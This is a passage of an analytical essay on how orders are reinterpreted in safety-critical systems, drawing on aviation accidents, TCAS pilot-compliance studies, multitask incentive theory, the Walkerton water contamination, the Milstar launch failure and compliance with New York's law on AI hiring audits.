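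Higher up, the European Command increased the air forces in the operation in September 1991 and withdrew many of the ground forces. It ordered the task force to write a supporting plan that reflected these changes. Staff began a revision that year, but investigators in 1994 found no evidence that anyone had updated the plan. In the meantime, a person essential to communication between the Air Force and the Army had left, and nobody had taken over his duties.

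The two services also worked from different instructions. The airspace order said that no aircraft could enter the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it. The helicopters had an official exemption, but the fighter pilots did not know about it and believed they were the first to enter that day. For at least two years, the Army's copy of the daily flying order had also lacked an instruction to change identification codes on entering the zone, so the helicopter crews never received it. The crews had not reinterpreted either order.

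The AWACS crew disagreed about who had to track which aircraft. The surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel, outside the zone. The other controllers thought surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported them. The AWACS crew's commander testified that nobody was specifically responsible for monitoring helicopters in the zone. Another controller recalled that an instructor had mentioned the helicopters in a briefing and added, "don't pay any attention to them". The commander of the whole task force, who had often flown on the Black Hawks as a passenger, believed that the AWACS was routinely tracking them.

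### Practical drift

Snook's term "practical drift" describes how everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure as people adapt to the work in front of them. One example is how AWACS crews handled helicopters. Formally, an "en route" controller guided aircraft to the no-fly zone and then handed them over to the zone's controller. But the helicopters usually went only to Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq. The crews thought two handovers in a few minutes were not worth the trouble, so they left the helicopters with the en route controller.

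This seemed safe until the day of the shootdown, when the helicopters flew on from Zakhu towards Irbil, a town deep in the zone. The pilots reported their route in code names, but the en route controller did not know which towns the names referred to and did not look them up. The zone controller did not know the helicopters were there.

An order can drift without anyone deciding to change it. A new crew may learn the current practice as if it were the procedure. The operation had instructors who flew with each new crew on its first mission and told it how people really did things. This was a sensible way to keep crews up to date, but it could also pass on unsafe habits. One of these instructors later testified that he had seen helicopters beyond Zakhu before and had not thought it necessary to brief crews on the code names.

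The crews may have had no procedure to drift from. The en route controller testified that the handover rules applied only to fighters. Snook reports that there were no written procedures for controlling helicopters, but Piper cites an AWACS manual that told crews to record helicopters' positions every two minutes over Iraq. If Snook is right, the crews were filling a gap their superiors had left, and the remedy would be to write a procedure rather than enforce an existing one.

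Snook and Leveson also explain the missing handover differently. Snook points to a broken radar console, which had forced the en route controller to move away from the zone controller and made it harder for them to talk. Leveson answers that en route controllers normally kept the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. Snook also suggests that coordination suffered because the crew had never trained together. Leveson finds this unconvincing because experienced controllers and instructors were confused too, and she thinks a lack of guidance from management is a more plausible cause. Her explanation fits the evidence better, since a console that broke that morning cannot explain an established habit.

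### Why superiors want orders interpreted

After the shootdown, the task force required the helicopter crews to keep strictly to the routes and times in the daily order. This made the helicopters easier to track, but it took away latitude the Army had needed, because the helicopters served changing local demands and their crews rarely knew exactly where they would fly until they were briefed at Zakhu.

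Superiors write orders for the conditions they can foresee, and following the same orders in other conditions can be unsafe. Some of Shattuck's company commanders, for example, kept to their task while the battalion's objective was in danger. The German army openly accepted this problem in its tradition of *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-oriented command, which later influenced American doctrine. Its commanders gave up some certainty of control so that their subordinates would act decisively in confusion. This depended on trust, and on superiors who knew their subordinates well enough to judge how much latitude each could handle.

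Giving subordinates latitude can also leave them uncoordinated. In Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave commanders a target, a direction and 48 hours, and told them not to ask for more men or weapons. This left him almost unable to influence the fighting. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later concluded that the campaign had relied too heavily on improvisation and had lacked strong control.

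In northern Iraq, some subordinates used their latitude to make flying safer. F-16 pilots often flew low enough to meet Army helicopters, but they did not receive the helicopters' schedules through the normal channels. Staff officers in the F-16 squadrons requested the schedules themselves, collected them from a mail point and passed them on at the daily briefings. The F-15 pilots, whose squadron was across the street, received no such warning. The staff officers did more than their instructions required without violating them, though it is impossible to know whether they prevented a collision.

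Leveson argues that local adaptations compensated for inadequate control from above during three years without an accident, but also hid the problems. The F-16 officers' initiative hid them from the task force commander. He was an active F-16 pilot and attended the officers' briefings, where he saw the Black Hawks' flight times and assumed that every squadron was receiving them.

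## Acting on different beliefs about the situation

A controller that carries out an order acts on its own process model. If that model differs from its superior's, the result can differ from what the superior wanted, even if nobody misread the order or objected to it. The plant manager who left a leaking pump connected, for example, might have understood his director's order perfectly and still believed that the other pump would last until Monday. Such differences are usually hard to measure. The people responsible for the contaminated water at Walkerton, Ontario, had different beliefs about how safe it was, and AI agents can have wrong beliefs about what their task permits. Aviation has the best records, because radar and flight recorders show, to within seconds, which orders a crew or a computer received and what it did next.

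### What a collision advisory orders

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board an aircraft that warns the crew about other aircraft and, in an emergency, tells the crew to climb or descend. The computer gives the order and the pilot carries it out, because TCAS does not move the controls itself.

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains how TCAS works. Once a second, the system sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply. It uses the replies to estimate each aircraft's distance, bearing and altitude, and projects the aircraft's path forward in a straight line. If this predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the crew hears "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The advisory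 consists of a spoken command, such as "climb, climb", and a target vertical speed on a display. The pilot should then disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

The system chooses between up and down by comparing a predicted climb with a predicted descent. In both predictions, the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds, accelerates vertically at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) and settles at 1,500 feet per minute, while the other aircraft carries on as before. The system picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two computers coordinate over a data link so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

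TCAS's process model therefore includes the pilot of its own aircraft, and an advisory may fail if the pilot reacts much more slowly than the designers assumed. The model also has gaps. TCAS often has better information than the crew about another aircraft's distance and altitude, but none about storms, aircraft without transponders or instructions from air traffic control. It also can't detect hills, so the designers blocked its advisories below 1,000 feet above the ground. Kuchar and Drumm cite these gaps as a major reason TCAS only advises. Pilots learn to follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

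### How pilots respond

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where Kuchar and Drumm worked, monitored the airspace around Boston for about 190 days between June 2005 and January 2006. Its radar recorded 1,725 advisories, roughly one for every 116 flight hours. Kuchar and Drumm report that, among the climb advisories, only 13 per cent of pilots' responses were as fast and as strong as the design assumes.

Michalski and Drozdowski, who worked for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later studied twelve months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022) covers 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and judges the pilots in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with the speed the advisory required. Method B allows the pilot 5 seconds to react,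 assumes acceleration at 0.25 g, and measures how far the vertical speed has changed since the advisory began.

| Advisories | Followed | Right direction, but weak or late | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, climb only (Kuchar and Drumm) | 13% | 63% | not given | 24% | not given |
| Europe, 1,032 of all types, Method A (Michalski and Drozdowski) | 38% | 24% | counted as weak | 34% | 5% |
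| Europe, 894 of all types, Method B | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| Europe, 148 climb only, Method B | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |

The two methods differ most on opposite responses. Suppose TCAS orders a climbing aircraft to level off, and after 8 seconds the pilot has slowed the climb but not yet stopped it. Method A counts this as opposite because the aircraft is still going up. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the climb became steeper. Even a pilot who reacts as the designers assumed can fail Method A, since a level aircraft needs about 8.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses. The share of pilots counted as flying against the order is therefore a third or almost none, depending largely on how much time the observer allows them.

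By either method, pilots followed at most about a third of climb and descend advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why, but other evidence points to differences between the information available to the pilots and to the system.

Sometimes the pilot can see the other aircraft. Around Boston, controllers often let pilots keep their distance by eye in clear weather, for example on approaches to two parallel runways. TCAS has no information about this arrangement and may issue an advisory anyway. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. Pilots had not followed 15 per cent of advisories, most often (in 45 per cent of those cases) because they had the other aircraft in sight. The radar study found far more incomplete responses than the survey did. One possible reason is that pilots who respond late or weakly think they have complied.

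If pilots ignored advisories mainly because they could see the other aircraft, they should do so mostly at low altitude, where other aircraft are easier to see. Michalski and Drozdowski say their data contradict this, because compliance was also poor at high altitude. However, Method A recorded opposite responses to 6 of 11 climb advisories below about 3,000 feet and only 2 of 28 above 29,000 feet. This is only weak evidence that sight matters, because many aircraft at low altitude are descending to land, and Method A would also count a slow reaction from them as opposite.

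Pilots also know what their own aircraft is about to do. Nearly two thirds of the European advisories told the crew to level off. These advisories typically arise when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet from another aircraft's. The crew expects to level off there, but TCAS, as Airbus explains, predicts from the current path. Many in the industry believe that pilots delay their response until they reach the altitude air traffic control cleared them for. The aircraft would usually level off as the crew expects. The advisory protects the occasional flight that doesn't, which neither the crew nor TCAS can identify in advance.

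Other pilots may hesitate to leave their assigned altitude. A US Federal Aviation Administration circular, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, mentions pilots' reluctance because of air traffic control clearances and fear of the agency's scrutiny afterwards. In the European data, 15 of the 22 aircraft that were flying level when they received a climb advisory showed no measurable response under Method B. Hesitation would explain this, although radar can't show what the pilots were thinking.

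Poor responses reduce the margin between aircraft. Among close encounters with a descend advisory, the average vertical gap was 407 feet when pilots followed it and 60 feet when they did the opposite, but these averages come from only four and two cases, respectively. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, point out that simulations have usually treated pilots as equally likely to respond in every encounter. This assumption can underestimate the risk of collision in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond.

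### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were both at 36,000 feet, on converging paths over southern Germany. Both had a working traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), but they collided near Überlingen. All 71 people on board died, according to the German air accident bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004).

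Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev's crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed theirs. In the Tupolev's cockpit, one man pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. Learmount, an aviation journalist, thinks the controller may have confirmed their decision when he repeated his instruction a few seconds later.

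The Tupolev's crew had conflicting orders from two superiors and chose one. The rules gave them poor guidance. In findings reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, the BFU described the TCAS regulations and procedures as "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the ambiguous international rules in different ways. The crew's choice therefore stemmed partly from reinterpretation of the rules at higher levels.

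Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU’s Überlingen Accident Report*, reconstructed the events from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. Comparing those viewpoints shows that the controller's order could have worked. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet. If the DHL jet had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, slightly more than the standard separation of 1,000 feet. The TCAS orders should also have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed them. The aircraft ended up on the same path because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the DHL crew followed TCAS.

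The controller did not know about the advisories. The DHL crew reported their "TCAS descent" by radio, but only seconds before the collision, and he did not take it in. He was working alone and also handling a late arrival at another airport. His employer, the Swiss company Skyguide, had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested.

TCAS also had a false model of the situation, because it kept predicting that the Tupolev would climb. The system can reverse an advisory that is not working. A reversal would have told the DHL jet to climb and the Tupolev to descend, which it was already doing. But under the logic then in use, only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal, and that was the Tupolev. Its computer calculated the separation as if the crew were obeying the advisory to climb. The result was adequate until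 the last few seconds, so the computer left the advisory in place.

Kuchar and Drumm add that giving the DHL aircraft priority would probably not have helped, because another rule allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically, and these two were closer than that throughout the encounter. Researchers monitoring European airspace identified ten events, including Überlingen, in which a crew flew against an advisory, no reversal came, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Eurocontrol estimated from this that such situations arose more than fifty times a year in Europe and might cause a collision every four years, though the estimate is rough because it is based on only ten events.

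### The Warsaw landing

In the Warsaw accident, the pilots gave the order to stop after touchdown, but the aircraft's computers failed to carry it out. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 approached Warsaw as a storm front passed over the airport. The crew of an earlier flight had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots flew faster than usual, as their manual required.

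An A320 brakes partly with reverse thrust from its engines and with spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Both are dangerous in the air, so the computers allowed the spoilers only when each main landing gear leg carried a load of about 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. They allowed reverse thrust only when both legs carried that load.

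The aircraft touched down so lightly that the left leg did not compress far enough to register a landing. On the wet runway, the wheels did not meet the speed condition either. The official findings in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* put the delay to the spoilers and reversers at about 9 seconds. The wheel brakes became effective about 13 seconds after touchdown. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 700 metres in 9 seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire, killing a crew member and a passenger.

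The conditions for deploying the spoilers also created a vicious circle. The wings were still producing lift, which took weight off the landing gear, and the computers kept the spoilers shut because there was too little weight on the gear. Deploying the spoilers would have removed the lift and helped put enough weight on the gear.

The pilots correctly believed they were on the ground, but they were wrong about the wind. They had added speed to protect themselves from wind shear, and by the time they landed the wind had become a strong tailwind, which further increased their speed over the ground. The investigators listed the heavy rain and the tailwind alongside the delay. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, objected to purely verbal arguments about the accident, because nobody can judge how much an effect matters without numbers. Blaming the computers alone,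 without calculating how much the rain and wind contributed, would repeat that mistake.

The crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 involved the opposite error to the one at Warsaw, where the computers wrongly blocked the pilots' order. During the approach, the captain pulled the thrust levers of the Boeing 777 back to idle, and the autothrottle entered a mode called "hold", in which it left the levers where he had put them. He believed the autothrottle was still controlling the aircraft's speed, but that was now his job. The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to just over 100, the aircraft struck a sea wall short of the runway, and three people died.

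### When an override protects

Engineers have good reasons to let a computer override a pilot. At Toronto in 1970, the first officer of an Air Canada DC-8 deployed the spoilers about 60 feet above the runway. The aircraft dropped, struck the ground and later broke up, killing all 109 people on board. A computer that blocked the spoilers until the wheels were on the ground would not have carried out that order. The rule that failed at Warsaw is meant to prevent this kind of accident.

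Pilots' freedom to reject an advisory is also deliberate, because they may know about a storm or a hill that TCAS cannot detect. A useful test of an override is to ask which controller's process model was closer to the true state, and whether either controller could have known that the models differed.

| Case | Nearer the true state | What could have revealed the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot near Boston ignores an advisory because the other aircraft is in sight | Usually the pilot | TCAS has no information about what the pilot sees, and the pilot may be watching the wrong aircraft |
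| Tupolev crew follow the controller instead of TCAS | TCAS about the other aircraft's likely descent; the crew about their own | The DHL crew's radio call; the Tupolev's own rate of descent |
| Computers at Warsaw delay the spoilers and reversers | The pilots | Other evidence of landing, such as the height above the runway |
| Asiana captain relies on the autothrottle for speed | The autothrottle, whose mode was displayed correctly | The mode display and the airspeed indicator |

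The answers help to choose a remedy. Better displays or training might help a pilot who has overlooked a mode, but they won't fix a computer whose sensors cannot detect a gentle landing. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly TCAS advisories using the autopilot. It should improve slow and weak responses, but a crew can still reject an advisory it believes is wrong.

The test works best in hindsight, when investigators know the true state. A designer has to decide in advance which side will prevail, and should consider how often each is likely to be wrong and how bad each error would be. Spoilers that open in the air can destroy an aircraft in seconds, while a short delay in opening them on the runway is usually harmless. This difference justifies some protection against early deployment, but not necessarily the thresholds that the A320 had at Warsaw.

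Another reason to limit overrides of TCAS is that each crew relies on the other to follow a coordinated advisory, so a pilot who makes a reasonable choice for one aircraft may endanger both. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, tells crews to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control. This rule resolves the conflict that the Tupolev's crew faced, but it occasionally makes a pilot obey a needless order.

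Eurocontrol's researchers also proposed a change to TCAS. The computer would check whether the aircraft was moving as the advisory required, instead of assuming that the pilots had obeyed. If it was not, the computer would base its predictions on the aircraft's real vertical speed. The proposal also removed the 100-foot rule, and together the changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority. TCAS version 7.1, which European rules now require, includes the new logic, though pilots can still override an advisory.

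## Contractors and regulated bodies with goals of their own

A controller can understand both the order and the situation correctly and still change the order because it wants something else. A water utility wants customers to stop complaining, a contractor wants to stay within budget, and an employer wants to hire people without risking a lawsuit. Controllers with such goals seldom refuse an order outright. They may do only the part that somebody measures, choose the cheapest reading the wording allows, or rank the order below cost, schedule or custom.

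### Effort follows the measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the effect of measurement in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, a "principal" hires an "agent" to do several tasks but can measure the results of some better than others. Rewarding a measurable task makes the agent work harder at it, but also gives the agent a reason to neglect the other tasks, because time spent on them doesn't earn the reward. One of their examples is paying teachers by test scores, which may lead them to neglect the curiosity and creative thinking that the tests don't measure.

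Suppose a fitter at a chemical plant tests relief valves and repairs the ones that fail. Testing protects people only if he also makes the repairs, and he has to test the valves to know which ones need repair, so his day is worth $10 times the hours of testing times the hours of repair to the plant. He is content to work eight hours for a fixed wage, and working t hours instead costs him the equivalent of 5(t − 8)² dollars in extra trouble or boredom. The company can measure his testing but not his repairs, and it considers paying him a bonus of $20 for each hour of testing.

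| Pay | Hours testing | Hours repairing | Value to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | $160 |
| Fixed wage plus the bonus | 10 | 0 | $0 |

On a fixed wage, the fitter doesn't mind how he divides his day, so he does as the company asks. With the bonus, each hour of repair would cost him $20 in bonus pay, so he stops repairing valves. He also works longer, until an hour off is worth more to him than $20, which happens at ten hours. The company pays an extra $200, and its broken valves are tested but not repaired.

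Holmström and Milgrom show that if the company can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best reward per hour of the measured task is V₁ − sV₂. V₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, V₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and s is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured one gains. When the fitter splits his day evenly, another hour of either task is worth $40 and each hour of testing displaces a full hour of repair, so the best bonus is 40 − 40, or nothing. If an hour of testing displaced only 15 minutes of repair, the best bonus would be $30. Where luck also affects the measurement, the reward should be weaker, because a cautious agent wants extra pay for taking on risk.

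The model suggests that the measurable and unmeasurable tasks should go to different people, so that a strong reward for one does not draw effort from the other. It doesn't measure how strongly real people respond to rewards. The simple version also assumes that the fitter has to do a test before he can report it. If he can record tests that never happened, he has an option that takes even less effort.

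### Chlorine at Walkerton

In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from manure on a farm into Well 5, one of the wells that supplied Walkerton, Ontario. More than 2,300 people fell ill and seven died. *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators*, a chapter of Justice Dennis O'Connor's Walkerton Inquiry report, describes how the utility had treated the town's water for the previous two decades.

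Under a chlorination bulletin from Ontario's Ministry of the Environment, groundwater had to contain at least 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre after 15 minutes of contact, before it reached the first customer, unless the source had proved free of dangerous bacteria. Chlorine gets used up as it reacts with contaminants, so operators can treat a low reading of the remaining chlorine (the "residual") as a warning that contamination is overwhelming the treatment.

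The ministry had reason to apply this standard to Well 5. A consultant's report in 1978 found signs of human or animal pollution and said that the supply "should definitely be chlorinated". At a meeting that November, the ministry, the town and the utility reached an understanding that the utility would maintain a chlorine residual of 0.5 mg/L at the well, measure it every day and record it on a daily sheet. But when the ministry approved the well in 1979, it attached no operating conditions, so the requirement was not legally binding. After an inspection in 1991, the ministry's inspector misstated the requirement, recommending between 0.3 and 0.5 mg/L.

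Stan Koebel, the utility's general manager, and his brother Frank, its foreman, were responsible for meeting the requirement. The table compares what the ministry wanted with what the utility did and what it recorded.

| Requirement | Practice | Record |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 mg/L of chlorine | Nine readings by inspectors in 1991, 1995 and 1998 ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 and averaged 0.27 | Usually 0.5 or 0.75 |
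| A reading every day | About one a week, and often a guess from a gauge on the chlorinator | Readings for days when nobody took one |
| 13 samples a month from the town's pipes | Eight or nine until 1998, some of them filled at the wells | Labels naming places around the town |
| Chlorination at all times | Well 7 ran without a chlorinator on 3–9 and 15–19 May 2000 | A rewritten sheet with chlorine readings for five days when there was no chlorinator |

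The brothers Stan and Frank Koebel believed that Walkerton's untreated water was safe, and they drank it at the wells. Stan did not know what *E. coli* was, and he thought any chlorine in the pipes, even 0.01 mg/L, was enough. Frank thought any drilled well was safe. Both believed the utility had developed Well 5 to provide softer water.

Stan and Frank Koebel also had goals that the requirement made harder to meet. Residents complained about the taste of chlorine, and Stan testified that he was trying to balance their complaints against the ministry's guidelines. Filling sample bottles at the wells saved a little time. When asked why they mislabelled the bottles, Stan said "complacency" and Frank said he "didn't need the aggravation".

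The daily sheets help separate what the operators believed from what they wanted. If they had only believed that 0.3 mg/L was safe, they could have written 0.3. They wrote 0.5 or 0.75, and Stan Koebel testified that the ministry's inspection reports had made the requirement abundantly clear. So the brothers had understood the order, and they made the false entries to hide what they were doing from the ministry. Their beliefs do help explain why they gave the requirement such a low priority, because chlorinating water they thought was already safe would take time and spoil the taste for no benefit.

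Custom also played a part. In 1979, nine years before Stan Koebel became general manager, an inspector measured a chlorine residual of 0.3 mg/L at Well 5, where the utility's sheet showed 0.5.

### What the ministry rewarded

The ministry's inspectors kept finding the same problems, which Stan Koebel repeatedly promised to fix. In July 1998, he wrote that the utility "will be maintaining" 0.5 mg/L, but according to the Walkerton Inquiry, he had no intention of doing so. The ministry did not check, and in August it thanked him for his cooperation. The following January, one of its officers praised a "noticeable improvement" in the waterworks.

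In May 1998 the ministry threatened the utility with a legally binding order, but only over the number of samples. In the following months the utility took roughly the required number but did not raise the chlorine. This resembles the fitter's response to his bonus, since the ministry could count the samples but nobody outside the utility measured the chlorine between inspections. The comparison is imperfect because a similar threat in 1997 had produced only a promise. Stan Koebel testified that the utility would have corrected the problems found in 1998 if the ministry had issued an order. His testimony served his own interests, but the utility's response on sampling lends it some support.

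The ministry had competing goals of its own. According to Leveson, the provincial government elected in 1995 set out to reduce spending and red tape. The ministry's budget fell by 42 per cent, and it lost 900 of the 2,400 staff who monitored and enforced environmental rules. It never scheduled a follow-up to the 1998 inspection. Stringfellow observes that a budget cut acts as a second order. Here, the ministry's remaining staff still had to enforce water standards, but they had also learned that enforcement was a low priority for the government.

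In 1996, the province also closed the government laboratories that tested drinking water, which had reported bad results to health officials as well as to the utility. Under the ministry's guidelines, private laboratories were supposed to do the same, but the ministry had no means of informing them about the guidelines. In 1997, it declined a request from the Ministry of Health to make reporting compulsory. The laboratory that Walkerton began using in May 2000 considered its results confidential and reported them only to its client.

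The elected commissioners who supervised the utility had little interest in water quality either. The utility also distributed electricity, an industry the province was restructuring at the time. One commissioner testified that electricity took up 75 per cent of their meetings, and Stan Koebel said he spent only 5 per cent of his time on water.

On 13 and 14 May 2000, Frank Koebel visited Well 5, did not measure the chlorine, and made false entries on the sheet. The inquiry concluded that daily readings probably would not have prevented the outbreak, but would very likely have made it much smaller. On 17 May, the laboratory told Stan Koebel that samples contained *E. coli*. Two days later, he assured health officials that the water was fine. He was hiding that Well 7 had been running without a chlorinator, although that well turned out not to be the source. If he had disclosed the results,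 officials would have issued a boil-water advisory by 19 May, two days earlier than they did, which would probably have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

### The Milstar satellite

On 30 April 1999, a Titan IV rocket took off from Cape Canaveral carrying Milstar, a military communications satellite worth about $800 million. An engineer preparing the flight data for the rocket's upper stage had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The number was used in a filter for measurements of how fast the vehicle was rolling. With the wrong value, the filter's output was a roll rate of about zero, so the flight computer kept issuing the wrong corrections. The upper stage tumbled, ran out of manoeuvring fuel and released the satellite into a useless orbit.

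Engineers put the numbers for each flight on a "load tape", which goes into the vehicle's computer. Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor, Honeywell wrote the software that measured the vehicle's motion, and Analex independently tested the flight software. Leveson examines their checks using the accident investigators' report.

| Who checked | What they checked | Why they missed the error |
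|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin's control engineer | A printout of the numbers on the tape | He compared it by eye with a list in a different number format |
| Lockheed Martin's quality assurance staff | The form approving the numbers | They looked only for the right signatures |
| Honeywell | Its own measurement software | It did not have the tape |
| Lockheed Martin's simulation laboratory | How the two companies' software worked together | It used simulated filter data based on the correct number |
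| Analex in Denver | Whether the software carried out the design | It tested with default numbers |
| Analex in Cleveland | The autopilot design | It received the correct number from the design documents |

Many of these people had false beliefs about one another's work. The control engineer did not know that a colleague had typed the numbers in by hand, or that no simulation would use them. The staff who made the tape did not know that Analex was testing without its numbers. The simulation laboratory and Analex in Denver both wrongly thought they could not test with the real numbers. The laboratory had been built to do so, but its staff had lost that knowledge during a series of corporate mergers. Leveson concludes that nobody tested the load tape and that everyone thought somebody else was doing it.

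The contractors' own goals and habits also affected how they understood their jobs. Lockheed Martin's quality assurance plan, recently updated to meet an international management standard, concentrated on whether each step was complete rather than how well it was done. Staff could satisfy the plan with little effort by collecting signatures. The quality staff also rated the preparation of the numbers as low risk because it had not caused trouble before. The satellite's manufacturer had asked for the filter early in the programme and later said it was unnecessary, but Lockheed Martin kept it out of habit, for "consistency".

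### From oversight to insight

At the time, the Air Force was moving from "oversight" of its contractors, in which government staff follow individual tasks, to "insight", in which they monitor the contractor's overall process and leave the tasks to the contractor. Insight needs fewer people, and the Air Force was also reducing its staff.

The programme office had almost nobody assigned to follow how Lockheed Martin developed and checked the software. It relied on an outside organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, for support, which it had cut by more than half since 1994. Officials considered the software "mature, stable" and free of past problems, so they put their remaining resources into hardware. This would have been a reasonable use of a small staff if past problems were a good guide to future ones, but they were a poor guide here because engineers prepared a new tape for each flight.

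At the launch site, managers had cut the number of engineers and left the rest to decide what to monitor. The plan for insight was still a draft. A week before the launch, a Lockheed Martin engineer there noticed that the roll rates looked wrong and left a voice message for colleagues in Denver. They attributed the difference to an expected change in the flight tape, without asking to see the data. On launch day, another engineer saw low roll rates and ran a check, but the check also used default numbers and found nothing wrong.

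Leveson criticises the Air Force for making the change without a detailed plan or clear responsibilities, and says similar flawed transitions contributed to several other aerospace accidents. It is less clear whether traditional oversight would have saved Milstar. The government had approved Analex's test plan, which left out the real numbers, and an official who supervised the approval form might also have looked only for signatures. Closer supervision would have helped only if somebody had asked which test used the actual tape. Nobody had that job, because the investigators could not identify anyone in charge of the whole software process.

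### Legal endogeneity

The contractors had specifications to work from, but companies often have to interpret a law that forbids something without defining it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination at work but gave little detail about what employers had to do to comply. She concluded that employers helped to decide what compliance meant, and called this "legal endogeneity" because part of the law's meaning comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

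In Edelman's account, employers first respond to a vague law by creating visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these to one another as protection against lawsuits, until most large employers have them. Lawyers then cite these structures in court. Judges begin to accept them as evidence that an employer treats people fairly, sometimes without asking whether they work, and the employers' interpretation of the law thus becomes part of the law.

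Edelman and four colleagues tested the last step in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time. This supports the theory, although published opinions leave out the many disputes that are settled. Some deference may also be justified, since a good grievance procedure can reduce discrimination.

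In STAMP terms, a lower-level controller reinterprets an order and its superior then adopts the new version. Comparing the order with practice would no longer reveal a problem, because the order has changed to match the practice. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. A personnel manager, for example, may believe that the law requires a grievance procedure.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

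New York City's Local Law 144 allows a test of Edelman's theory on a newer law. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check each tool for racial and gender bias every year. They must publish the results and tell job applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere, examined what employers had done five months after the law took effect. Acting as job seekers, 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

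These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool if the employer does any of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

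Suppose two employers rent the same software for ranking applicants. One gives the ranking 60 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent, so it must publish an audit. The other weighs the two equally and need not publish one, provided it does not use the ranking to overrule the interviewers. An outsider could not tell what weights either employer uses.

The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding an audit. Some may have changed their behaviour because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided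 the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published audit could help somebody bring a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost much more. Audits report an "impact ratio", the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but under a federal rule of thumb a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may select groups at such similar rates, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

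*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers hire their own auditors, much as AI developers hire some of the contractors who evaluate their models. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 44 reports, which covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*, three firms produced more than half of the published audits. A few private companies therefore have considerable influence over what a bias audit involves.

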